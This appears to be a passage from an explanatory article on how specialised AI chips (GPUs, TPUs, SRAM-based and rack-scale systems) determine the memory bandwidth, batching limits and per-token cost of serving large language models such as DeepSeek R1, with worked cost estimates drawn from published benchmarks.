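# Specialised chips for neural networks, from TPUs to neuromorphic processors: which models they make affordable to run

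## What running a neural network asks of a chip

An AI accelerator is a processor whose design centres on the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and its rivals developed for drawing images. Researchers adopted it for neural networks because both jobs require many multiplications in parallel. Google has used its own design, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), since 2015. Other companies and laboratories have developed chips that differ more from the GPU, including chips that hold a model in memory on the processor itself, a chip with one particular model wired into it, memory chips that do arithmetic, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the workings of nervous systems. None of these has displaced the GPU, which still brings in about 80% of accelerator revenue, according to an estimate cited in the survey *AI Hardware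 Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

Accelerators are used for training, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs are good, and for inference, in which someone runs the finished model to get an answer. The developer pays for training roughly once per model, but inference costs money on every request, so its cost largely determines who can afford to offer or use a model. Language models produce text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and inference cost is often measured as the hardware and electricity cost of a million output tokens.

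Vendors tend to advertise accelerators by arithmetic speed, but that figure is mostly irrelevant when a large language model writes an answer, because of how the model generates text.

### Prefill and decode

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the machine that runs it has to store them all. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB. Engineers often round the weights to fewer bits, which is called quantisation, and at 8 bits the same model takes up 70 GB. Patel and Singh describe methods that reduce weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. The intermediate results of the calculation are harder to round, because in larger models a few of them are about a hundred times larger than the rest.

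The chip produces each token by combining the text so far with the model's weights, layer by layer. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token.

The work comes in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next block. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, and it must finish each token before starting the next. It therefore fetches all the weights again for every token and does two operations with each weight.

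The phases have different bottlenecks on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022. The chip can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second from its 80 GB of memory. If a user sends an 8,000-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, prefill takes about 1.1 quadrillion operations, or 0.57 seconds at the chip's peak rate. Reading the weights once takes 0.02 seconds, so arithmetic takes 27 times as long and limits the speed. If the model then writes 8,000 tokens, the chip reads 70 GB from memory 8,000 times, which takes nearly three minutes. The arithmetic units are almost idle during this phase because memory limits the speed.

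For each token of the conversation, the model computes a "key" and a "value" in every layer. These are short lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens to work out which earlier parts of the text are relevant. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in memory beside the weights, in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token the user sends or receives, and the chip rereads it for every new token.

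Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip, so large operators often run them on separate machines. One group of processors processes the prompts and sends the finished KV caches over the network to a second group, which generates the answers. The operator can then size each group separately, and one user's long prompt no longer interrupts other users' answers. The drawback is more network traffic, since a cache can run to gigabytes.

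### HBM and SRAM

An accelerator's speed in decode depends on its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read per second. Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, is cheap and has a large capacity, but its connection to the processor is narrow. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of memory cells on thin chips, stacked right beside the processor, with a thousand or more connections per stack. According to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), a current HBM stack holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB a second, 32 times the bandwidth of an ordinary memory module, which holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB a second. The H100 has five HBM stacks of an earlier generation.

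SRAM is even faster because it sits on the processor. The first chip from Groq, an American start-up, reads its SRAM at about 80 TB a second, about 24 times the H100's rate. But an SRAM cell needs several transistors, while a DRAM cell needs only one and a capacitor, and Groq's chip holds only 230 MB, about a three-hundredth of the 70 GB model. SRAM has also shrunk more slowly than the rest of the chip. According to a blog post by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, a 7-nanometre process fits about a fifth as much SRAM per square millimetre as ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have given.

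### One H100, one model, and too few users

The same 70-billion-parameter model can run at 8 bits on one H100 for a single user. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is this size. It is old, and this example uses it only because its dimensions are public and the numbers are round. The chip has to read all 70 GB of weights from memory for each token. It reads 3.35 TB a second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second, however much arithmetic it can do. At that speed the model uses 6.7 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of the chip's 1,980 trillion.

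Batching addresses this by generating several users' answers in step. The chip reads each block of weights once and applies it to all of them, so ten users would together get almost ten times the output of one for the same weight traffic. However, each user needs a separate KV cache.

The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions:

cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

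The 2 stands for one key and one value. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model uses Llama 3 70B as a worked example, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, the same shape as the 3.1 version. That makes 163,840 numbers per token, or about 164 kB at 8 bits each. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 1.3 GB. The H100 has 10 GB left after the weights, so it can hold seven such conversations, or three at 16 bits per cached number. A conversation of 128,000 tokens would take 21 GB even at 8 bits and would not fit.

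Seven users also slow one another slightly, because the chip now reads their caches as well as the weights. A formula from the same textbook, How To Scale Your Model, in its chapter *All About Transformer Inference*, gives the shortest possible time for a step in which each user gets one token:

step time = (users × cache per user + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

With seven users, the chip reads 79 GB at 3.35 TB a second, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each user gets 42 tokens a second, and the chip produces 296 in total, six times as many as with one user. It still uses only 2% of its arithmetic capacity.

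An operator can fit more users in two ways. The first is to use 4-bit weights, which shrink the model to 35 GB, leaving room for 34 conversations and raising the total to about 1,430 tokens a second. The second is to add another H100 and split the model across the pair. The weights still take up 70 GB of the combined memory, so all the memory the second chip adds goes to caches. The pair can then serve 68 users at a total of about 2,860 tokens a second, nearly ten times the output from twice the hardware. Large operators therefore gain an advantage from their size that small ones cannot match. These figures ignore the time the chips spend communicating, which becomes the next obstacle as more chips are added.

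Serving more users at once brings diminishing returns once their caches are larger than the weights. The textbook chapter gives the example of an older 13-billion-parameter model with unusually large caches, running on eight TPUs. One user gets about 200 tokens a second, and sixteen users, who fill the memory, get 790 in total. Even with unlimited memory, 240 users would get only 960 in total. Model designers have since shrunk the cache, mainly by letting several parts of the model share one set of keys and values. With a cache a fifth of the size, sixteen users would get about 2,200 tokens a second in total.

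### Ridge point and compute per gigabyte

Two ratios sum up how well a chip's proportions suit this work. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) bases its whole analysis on them. The paper argues for a memory-heavy card from the Taiwanese company Skymizer, and Yuan and Long thank Skymizer's chief executive for help with the card's prices and specifications, so their comparisons with that card deserve caution. Anyone can check the ratios themselves, because each divides one published specification by another.

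A chip's ridge point is its peak compute divided by its memory bandwidth. A task must perform at least that many operations per byte it reads to keep the arithmetic units busy. Decode for one user performs about two operations per byte with 8-bit weights and about four with 4-bit weights. Dividing the H100's ridge point of 591 by these figures gives the number of simultaneous users needed to keep its arithmetic units busy, about 296 with 8-bit weights and 148 with 4-bit weights. The H100 in the worked example had room for seven users with 8-bit weights and 34 with 4-bit weights.

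Compute per gigabyte is peak compute divided by memory capacity. The model determines how much memory a buyer needs, and buying that memory also means buying the compute that comes with it, whether or not the buyer needs it. Yuan and Long calculate this ratio at 16-bit precision, in TFLOPS (trillions of operations a second) per gigabyte, but calculate the ridge point at 8-bit precision.

| Device | Memory | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Compute per gigabyte (TFLOPS/GB) |
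|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 591 | 12.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 412 | 7.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 584 | 12.5 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 493 | 6.8 |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 626 | 12.0 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (desktop) | 128 GB | 916 | 0.98 |
| Groq, original chip | 0.23 GB | 9 | 817 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 6 | 2,841 |

The data-centre chips are much alike, whoever makes them. They have plenty of compute and relatively little memory, and they pay off only for an operator who can serve many users at once. The DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, has far less compute relative to its memory, but it reads that memory so slowly that its ridge point is the highest of all. This matters less to someone who runs a model alone and can accept the speed, because idle arithmetic units are a waste mainly when the buyer has paid a lot for them.

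Groq's chip and the WSE-3, which Cerebras makes from an entire silicon wafer, keep everything in SRAM, so a couple of users are enough to fill their arithmetic units. But storing the 70 GB model's weights alone would take more than 300 Groq chips, which together have about 57,000 TFLOPS of compute, compared with 990 for the one H100 that holds the same weights.

The two SRAM rows are also less reliable than the others. Their bandwidth figures add up all the small memories scattered across the chip, so they are not quite comparable to the rate at which a GPU reads a separate memory. Yuan and Long say that they halve any throughput figure that assumes many zeros among the numbers, but their 2,841 for Cerebras matches the company's headline 125,000 TFLOPS, unhalved, divided by 44 GB. According to Patel and Singh, that headline is a "sparse" figure with no dense equivalent on record. Cerebras's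 true ratios for dense arithmetic are therefore lower by an unknown amount, though even if they were ten times lower, it would still have far more compute per gigabyte than the GPUs.

### Mixture of experts

Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of each layer consists of many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. At 4 bits per parameter, the chip has to read about 18.5 GB per token, compared with about 335 GB for a conventional ("dense") model of the same size. This cuts the memory bandwidth needed by a factor of 18, but all 335 GB must still be stored because the next token may need any of the experts.

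Routing tokens to experts also makes batching less effective. Yuan and Long give the example of two users of DeepSeek-R1. About 8 GB of the weights serve every token, so the users share that read. The other 10 GB or so are experts, and the users' tokens nearly always need different ones. The read per token therefore falls from 18.5 GB to about 14.5 GB, whereas a dense model would halve it. With many more users, tokens begin to share experts, but slowly. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert processes one token in 32 on average, and filling the arithmetic units takes 32 times as many users. On an H100, that means about 4,700 users instead of 148.

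A high ratio of compute to memory is most wasteful here. Yuan and Long estimate that the model takes up roughly 400 GB with 4-bit weights. The H100 has 12.4 TFLOPS per gigabyte, so buying enough H100s to hold the model means buying about 5,000 TFLOPS. Serving one user at 20 tokens a second takes about 1.5 TFLOPS.

### What a token costs

Yuan and Long turn all this into money with one formula:

cost per million tokens = (purchase price ÷ 17,520 hours + power in kilowatts × electricity price per kilowatt-hour) ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

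The formula spreads the purchase price over 17,520 hours, which is two years of running day and night, and uses an electricity price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A server with eight H100s is assumed to cost $350,000 and draw 5 kilowatts. That works out to $20 an hour for the purchase and $1 for electricity, or about $2.60 an hour for each GPU, which is close to the cost of renting one. The formula leaves out staff, buildings and interest on the purchase price.

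Applied to the 70-billion-parameter model from above, with 8,000 tokens of conversation per user and caches at 8 bits, it gives:

| Set-up | Users | Total tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, 8-bit weights | 1 | 47 | $15.50 |
| One H100, 8-bit weights | 7 | 296 | $2.46 |
| One H100, 4-bit weights | 34 | 1,430 | $0.51 |
| Two H100s, 8-bit weights | 68 | 2,860 | $0.51 |

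The speeds are theoretical maximums, so these are minimum costs. How To Scale Your Model has a similar estimate for TPUs, with a warning that real throughput would probably be about half. The same model on the same chip costs thirty times less per token when 34 people share it at lower precision than when one person uses it alone. For DeepSeek-R1, Yuan and Long's formula gives costs from $0.26 to $21, depending on the number of GPUs and users.

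These numbers depend heavily on the assumption of full use. If requests fill the eight-GPU server for only half the hours in the two years, the purchase cost per useful hour rises to $40, plus $1 or $2 of electricity depending on what the server draws while idle, and the cost per token doubles. At full use, doubling the electricity price would add about 5%, and writing the server off over four years would lower the hourly cost to about $11, if the machine were still worth running by then. An office that uses its machine only during working hours would pay far more per token than the table shows, while a cloud provider with customers in every time zone should come closer to the table's figures.

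### The energy of moving data, and the price of memory

Electricity is a small part of that bill, but it limits how many accelerators a data centre can host, and most of it is used to move numbers. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for reading a 64-bit number from DRAM outside the chip, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. These widely quoted values come from estimates by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz for the 45-nanometre chips of more than a decade ago, and they overstate today's gap. The first lesson in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) is that the parts of a chip improve at unequal rates. The Cadence post on that paper gives the figures from 45 to 7 nanometres: the energy of an operation fell 2.6 times on average, that of an SRAM read only 1.3 to 2.4 times,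 and that of a DRAM read 6.3 times. The gap between DRAM reads and arithmetic has therefore narrowed, but a DRAM read still uses over a hundred times as much energy. On the newer figures, one pass over the 70 GB model takes roughly 2 to 4 joules. When seven users share the pass, each token uses a seventh of that, so batching saves energy as well as money.

Memory speed has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, report that the compute of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. Their compute figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks hardly use, so it is a better guide to the direction of the trend than to its size. The device table gives some reason to doubt the forecast, at least in the short run. The B200, which came after the H100, has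 almost the same ridge point, and the H200 has a lower one because Nvidia kept the H100's compute and improved the memory.

HBM has become more expensive while ordinary memory has become cheaper. Ma and Patterson found that between 2023 and 2025 the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose to 1.35 times its earlier level, and the price of its bandwidth rose just as much. Between 2022 and 2025 the price of a gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 times its earlier level. Their HBM series comes from a 2024 report by Citi's analysts, so the most recent figures must be forecasts. Ma and Patterson attribute the rise to taller stacks of denser chips, which are harder to make and package.

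Li (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* that the 2026 shortage raised the price of conventional memory too. Ma and Patterson regard that surge as temporary and expect the prices of conventional memory and HBM to diverge again in the long run. If they are right, a machine that keeps a model's weights in conventional memory should become steadily cheaper relative to one that uses HBM, though it will still generate text more slowly for each user.

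## DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on GPU clusters

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025 and an updated version that May. Stronger open-weight models have appeared since, but engineers still compare serving systems on R1 because its dimensions are public and many groups have measured it. In *InferenceMAX*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, add that they believe R1's design is the best open match for the large closed models of companies such as OpenAI. If they are right, the cost of serving R1 is a rough guide to the cost of serving those models.

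Published costs for R1 range from about $0.10 to about $21 per million output tokens. The number of GPUs sharing the work explains some of that range, but less than the usual comparison suggests.

### From 148 users to 4,700

With 4-bit weights, a dense model needs about 148 simultaneous users to fully use an H100's arithmetic units. R1 needs 32 times as many, about 4,700, because its router sends each token to only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer.

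Small groups of users share few expert reads. Sixteen users make 128 requests for experts in each layer. If the router picks experts at random, these requests fall on about 102 different experts, so sharing saves only a fifth of the reads. A hundred users make 800 requests, which cover about 245 of the 256 experts, and each expert then processes about three tokens per read. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes the same growth, with the weights needed for each step rising almost in proportion to the number of users until the system reads nearly the whole model each time.

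The estimate of 4,700 users is somewhat too high for the whole model. Yuan and Long apply the factor of 32 to everything the chip reads, but about 8 GB of R1's weights are used for every token. If those weights are counted separately, the same method gives about 2,600 users for the whole model and 4,700 for the expert weights alone. Both figures are for one copy of the model, however many chips hold it, because adding chips raises arithmetic speed and reading speed together.

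Extra chips add memory for more users' conversations. Yuan and Long estimate that a server with eight H100s can hold the caches of about 2,200 conversations of 32,000 tokens each. Even with that many, each expert would get only about 69 tokens per step, and DeepSeek's software for expert arithmetic needs blocks of about 128 to run at full speed. In practice the server handles far fewer conversations. Yuan and Long calculate that it uses about 0.6% of its peak arithmetic speed with a hundred users and 0.03% with one.

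### Spreading one copy over many GPUs

Expert parallelism gives each GPU only a few experts per layer. DeepSeek's production system spreads the model over 144 GPUs for decode and 32 for prefill, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Each decode GPU holds about two experts per layer.

During a decode step, each GPU serves its own group of users and stores their caches. When a token reaches an expert layer, the GPU sends the token's intermediate values to the GPUs that hold the eight chosen experts. Each GPU collects the tokens that arrive from all the others, reads its few experts once, and applies them to the whole batch. It returns the results to the GPUs that sent the tokens, which combine them and move on to the next layer.

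The saving comes from keeping fewer copies of the model. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares 32 GPUs that share one copy with five groups of eight that each hold a full copy. At each step, the group of 32 reads 671 billion weights, or about 21 billion per GPU, while the five smaller groups together read 3.35 trillion. Each GPU in the larger group also holds fewer weights, which leaves more memory for caches and lets it serve more users.

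The method requires a lot of communication between GPUs, because every expert layer needs two exchanges in which each GPU sends data to all the others, or about 120 exchanges per step. The GPUs also have to wait for the slowest one, and this wait grows with the number of GPUs because some experts are used more than others. DeepSeek's software counts how often the router picks each expert and places extra copies of the busy ones on other GPUs. It also splits each batch of user requests in two, so that the GPUs can process one half while the other half's data is in transit.

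LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source reproduction on twelve servers of eight H100s each. The developers tested prefill and decode separately. With 2,000-token prompts, decode on nine servers (72 GPUs) reached 22,282 tokens a second per server, or about 2,800 per GPU. This uses roughly 21% of the H100's peak arithmetic rate.

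### Where the $21 and the $0.26 come from

An eight-H100 server costs $21 an hour by Yuan and Long's formula. It can serve about 16 users at a comfortable reading speed of 17 tokens a second each, or about 270 tokens a second in total. That is 0.98 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $21 per million. With a hundred users, the server can reach 620 tokens a second, which lowers the cost to $9.41 per million, but each user then gets only six tokens a second, slower than most people read.

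Multiplying LMSYS's rate per GPU by the cluster's 96 GPUs gives 963 million tokens an hour. The twelve servers cost $252 an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.26, about eighty times less.

The division is correct in both cases, but the inputs differ. LMSYS measured decode on nine servers and assumed that unlimited other machines processed the prompts. If nine servers generate text and the other three process prompts, the cost rises to $0.35. Yuan and Long give no speed per user for the cluster, so the comparison may be between a comfortable speed and a slow one.

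The figure of 270 tokens a second is a bigger problem. It comes from one developer's benchmarks on GitHub and is far below what the hardware allows. With 16 users, the 102 experts and the shared weights add up to about 135 GB per step. Eight H100s together read 26.8 TB a second, so each step takes at least five milliseconds and the server could generate at most about 3,200 tokens a second. This estimate leaves out the caches, the traffic between the GPUs and the uneven load on them, and real systems often reach half of it or less. This server reaches only 8%, mainly because of its software.

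Two sets of measurements on the same chip support this. LMSYS ran V3, which has the same architecture as R1, in the ordinary way, with a separate copy of the model on each pair of servers (16 GPUs). The 72-GPU arrangement was 5.2 times faster, which puts the pairs at about 4,300 tokens a second per server, or $1.36 per million tokens. Spreading the experts more widely therefore accounts for only a factor of about five in the eightyfold gap. The remaining factor of 16 is the difference between one weak benchmark and a well-tuned two-server system.

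The other set comes from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's continuously updated successor to its InferenceMAX benchmark. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives $1.19 per million tokens for H100s at 40 tokens a second per user, at an hourly cost of $1.17 per GPU. Prompts and answers are about the same length in this test, so these figures imply roughly 1,100 output tokens a second for every eight GPUs. The runs needed more than one server because the 8-bit weights take up 671 GB and one server has 640 GB of GPU memory.

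### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek described its production system on 1 March 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The system runs on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Over 24 hours, it processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to Analytics Vidhya. Each decode server generated an average of 14,800 tokens a second, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. Renting the GPUs at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour would have cost $87,072 for the day.

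The bill implies about 227 servers. Dividing the tokens by the rate per server gives nearly the same total, with about 131 servers for decode and 95 for prefill. Processing prompts therefore took about two-fifths of the servers, even though DeepSeek could reuse stored results for 56% of the input. Dividing the whole day's cost by the output tokens gives $0.52 per million, or $0.68 at Yuan and Long's hourly rate. With all its costs charged to output, this large real service is therefore about one-thirtieth as expensive per token as their single server, and two to three times as expensive as their cluster.

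The table applies Yuan and Long's $21 an hour to every system, so that only throughput differs.

| System | Output tokens per second for every eight GPUs | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 server, 16 users (Yuan and Long) | 270 | $21 |
| One H100 server, 100 users (Yuan and Long) | 620 | $9.41 |
| Several H100 servers, 40 tokens/s per user (SemiAnalysis) | 1,100 | $5.40 |
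| Groups of 16 H100s, decode only (LMSYS) | 4,300 | $1.36 |
| 144 H800s, decode only (DeepSeek) | 14,800 | $0.39 |
| 72 H100s, decode only (LMSYS) | 22,300 | $0.26 |

The lowest costs depend on having very many users. One of DeepSeek's 144-GPU decode units writes about 12,700 answers at once, each at 21 tokens a second, and the whole service averaged over 90,000. An operator with less demand pays for idle machines. When requests fill only a fifth of the 72-GPU system, its cost per token is at least as high as that of fully used groups of 16 GPUs. Yuan and Long put the purchase price of a cluster at $4 million to $13 million, so an operator has to be sure of its demand before buying one.

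### Racks that join 72 GPUs

Nvidia addresses the communication problem with the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. In an ordinary server, eight GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, at 900 GB a second each. Traffic to other servers uses a network that, in the set-up SemiAnalysis tested, carries about 50 GB a second per GPU, one-eighteenth as much. The cabinet connects all 72 GPUs by NVLink, so the experts can be spread over 32 GPUs without sending their traffic over the slower network.

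This lets a GPU start computing on the tokens that have already arrived while the rest are in transit. If the link is fast enough, the last tokens arrive before the GPU has finished with the earlier ones. Over the slower network, they arrive too late and the GPU has to wait.

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the GB200 NVL72 cabinet with linked servers that each have eight B200s, GPUs of the same generation. The runs date from 22 May 2026. Both systems used 4-bit weights and separate machines for prefill and decode, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. The costs per token count prompt and answer tokens together, so the cost per output token is about double.

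| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 cabinet, cost per million tokens | B200 servers, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.044 | $0.044 |
| 60 | $0.056 | $0.059 |
| 100 | $0.091 | $0.178 |
| 125 | $0.149 | $0.576 |
| 175 | $0.743 | $1.264 |
| 250 | $3.296 | $2.807 |

At ordinary chat speeds, the cabinet saves almost nothing. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB of memory, which fits a 4-bit copy of R1 and about a terabyte of caches. They can therefore serve hundreds of users without help from other servers. In one configuration, 20 B200s (four for prefill and two decode groups of eight) handled 1,214 requests at once, gave each user 74 tokens a second and cost $0.08 per million tokens. By Yuan and Long's formula, those GPUs used about 12% of their peak arithmetic capacity.

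This undercuts a central claim of Yuan and Long's paper, which appeared two months after the runs. They write that an operator of a large mixture-of-experts model must either run 96 to 320 GPUs or accept single-digit utilisation. That is fairly accurate for the H100, but 20 B200s are enough to avoid such low utilisation, though the operator still needs more than a thousand simultaneous requests.

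The cabinet has its largest advantage at 125 tokens a second per user, where it is nearly four times cheaper. At that speed, the groups are large enough for wide spreading to save many reads, and each step must finish so quickly that a slow network delays it. At higher speeds, the operator can serve only a few users at a time, and their tokens fit within eight GPUs. The cabinet's higher hourly cost ($2.21 per GPU against $1.95) then makes it more expensive at 225 tokens a second and above.

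These numbers are less stable than they look in the table. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues found the cabinet four times cheaper than every other system at about 35 tokens a second per user, but the other systems were all single servers. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues measured almost three times as many tokens per GPU on the cabinet as on a B200 at 60 tokens a second, and no advantage at 130. By May, the ratio at 60 had fallen to 1.2, and the advantage was largest at 125. The hardware stayed the same, but some of these runs used different settings, such as the number of bits, and software for both systems kept improving.

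InferenceX is the best public evidence on this question, and it is partly independent. SemiAnalysis publishes the code and runs the tests itself, but Nvidia and AMD provide machines and their engineers help choose the settings, so the results show each company's hardware near its best. The tests use random text and switch off the reuse of stored prompts, which makes them more demanding than real conversations. Patel and colleagues therefore treat their costs as an upper limit, although the figures leave out idle time, which would raise them.

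Newer cabinets beat the H100 by much larger margins. At July 2026 hardware prices, with both systems using 8-bit weights, the GB300 NVL72, a later version of the cabinet, costs $0.08 per million tokens at 40 tokens a second per user, against $1.19 for the H100. At 99 tokens a second, the costs are $0.29 and $13.92. The H100 falls so far behind at high speeds because it can serve only a few users at a time, so the cost of the whole group of GPUs is divided among fewer people.

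Memory capacity matters as well as link speed. The GB300 has 288 GB per GPU, 50% more than the GB200. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 gave 2.31 times the performance per dollar at middling speeds on DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro, although each GPU costs 20% more to run. The gain came from a wider arrangement of GPUs that the extra memory allowed and that would not fit on the GB200 cabinet.

### How much of the saving comes from the chip

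Newer machines also run newer software, so a lower cost on a newer machine can reflect both. Multi-token prediction is the clearest example of a saving from software alone. R1's training gave it extra parts that guess several tokens ahead. The model then checks all the guesses in one pass, and if they are right, a single read of the weights yields several tokens. The checking uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. In one comparison, Patel and colleagues found that it cut the cost of R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens under otherwise identical conditions, with no significant loss of accuracy. The gain is smaller with very large batches, which leave fewer arithmetic units idle.

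Routine updates to the serving software also raise throughput, mostly on new chips. Between October 2025 and February 2026, throughput on the B200 doubled at some speeds under one popular program. The GB200 cabinet's maximum throughput rose 20% in little more than a month. In a comparable test, the H200, a chip from the H100's generation, gained nothing in four months because its software was already close to the hardware's limit. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers raised performance on DeepSeek V4 more than a hundredfold within 26 days of the model's release, mostly because the software worked so badly on the first day.

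The most widely repeated example concerns gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight mixture-of-experts model with about 120 billion parameters. In a blog post about the first InferenceMAX results, Nvidia claimed that software had cut the model's cost on the B200 fivefold in two months, to two cents per million tokens, which implies a starting point of about ten cents. SemiAnalysis's *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* supports the end point, listing the B200 at $0.02 when each user gets 155 tokens a second. The cost doubles to $0.04 at 243 tokens a second, so the fall from ten cents to two means little unless both figures refer to the same speed, and Nvidia's summary does not give one.

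At 117 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis puts gpt-oss-120b at $0.03 on the B200 and $0.12 on the H100, a ratio of 4.3 before rounding. If Nvidia's starting figure was for a similar speed, the B200 with its early software cost about as much per token as an H100 does now, and buyers saved almost nothing until the software improved.

Raw specifications explain only part of that factor of 4.3. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, and in SemiAnalysis's figures it costs 1.7 times as much per hour, so its specifications account for a factor of about 1.4 per dollar. The remaining factor of roughly three comes from larger batches, the B200's ability to calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, and software written to use both. Some of this remaining gain is also due to the chip, because the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic units.

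Hardware's share of the saving on gpt-oss-120b is thus between a factor of 1.4 and the full 4.3, and the benchmark data cannot narrow that range. Results for AMD's MI355X show why the effects of hardware and software are hard to separate. With 8-bit weights and the same serving program, the MI355X roughly matches the B200 on R1. When Patel and colleagues combined 4-bit weights with separate prefill machines, it fell well behind, although they calculated from a model of the hardware that this combination should beat a single server.

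All of these comparisons hold the model fixed. Whatever the chip, the price of a given quality of answer also falls when developers train smaller models to match older, larger ones, and when sellers accept lower margins. Margins can be wide. DeepSeek calculated that its day of traffic would have brought in $562,027 if it had billed every token at R1's list price, more than six times the cost of the GPUs. In February 2026 the cloud company Crusoe was charging $5.40 per million output tokens for R1, and Patel and colleagues estimated that these cost Crusoe at most $2.96, assuming H200s and current software.

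## Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño: chips designed by companies that run the models

The price of a GPU includes the seller's profit margin. Google has avoided that margin since 2015 by designing its own accelerators, the TPUs, and OpenAI plans to begin using its own chip, Jalapeño, at the end of 2026. Both companies also know which models they will run, so they can choose a chip's memory, arithmetic and network to suit those models.

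### The first TPU and the systolic array

In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data-centre capacity to run the neural networks that recognised the speech. They designed a chip only for inference and had it running in the data centres 15 months later. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) describes the chip.

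The core of the chip is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 small cells. The chip first loads 65,536 weights into the grid, one per cell, and they stay there. Input numbers then enter from one side and move one cell along their row each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. Finished sums come out at the bottom.

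An ordinary processor fetches the numbers for each multiplication from nearby memory and writes the result back. The grid reads each input number once, uses it in 256 multiplications, and writes the running sums to memory only when they are complete. At every tick the chip reads 256 inputs, does 65,536 multiplications and stores 256 results. Since a memory read uses more energy than an arithmetic operation, this saves most of the power.

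A TPU works well only if it uses each block of weights many times. If it uses a block for only one list of inputs, it loads 65,536 weights to do 65,536 multiplications, and the loading takes much longer than the arithmetic. This happens when it generates text for one user at a time, so a TPU needs batches as much as a GPU does.

The 2017 paper compared the TPU with an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU on six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 15 times as fast as the K80 and 29 times as fast as the Intel chip. It did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The K80 was an old design when the paper came out, and Nvidia replied that its newer P40 was about twice as fast as the TPU.

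The first TPU also had slow external memory, which it read at 34 GB a second. This gives a ridge point of about 2,700 operations per byte, more than four times the H100's. Memory speed limited four of the six networks, even though the largest of the six had only 100 million weights. The engineers calculated that giving the chip the K80's memory would have tripled its speed.

Later TPUs kept the systolic array, a design that affects which models they run cheaply. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that the software pads any matrix narrower than the grid with zeros, and the cells that multiply zeros do no useful work. Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has a grid 256 cells wide. Llama 3 8B has 128 numbers per attention head, so its attention arithmetic can use at most half of the cells. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have 64 and can use at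 most a quarter. GPUs work on small tiles and lose almost nothing on these models.

### TPU 8t for training, TPU 8i for inference

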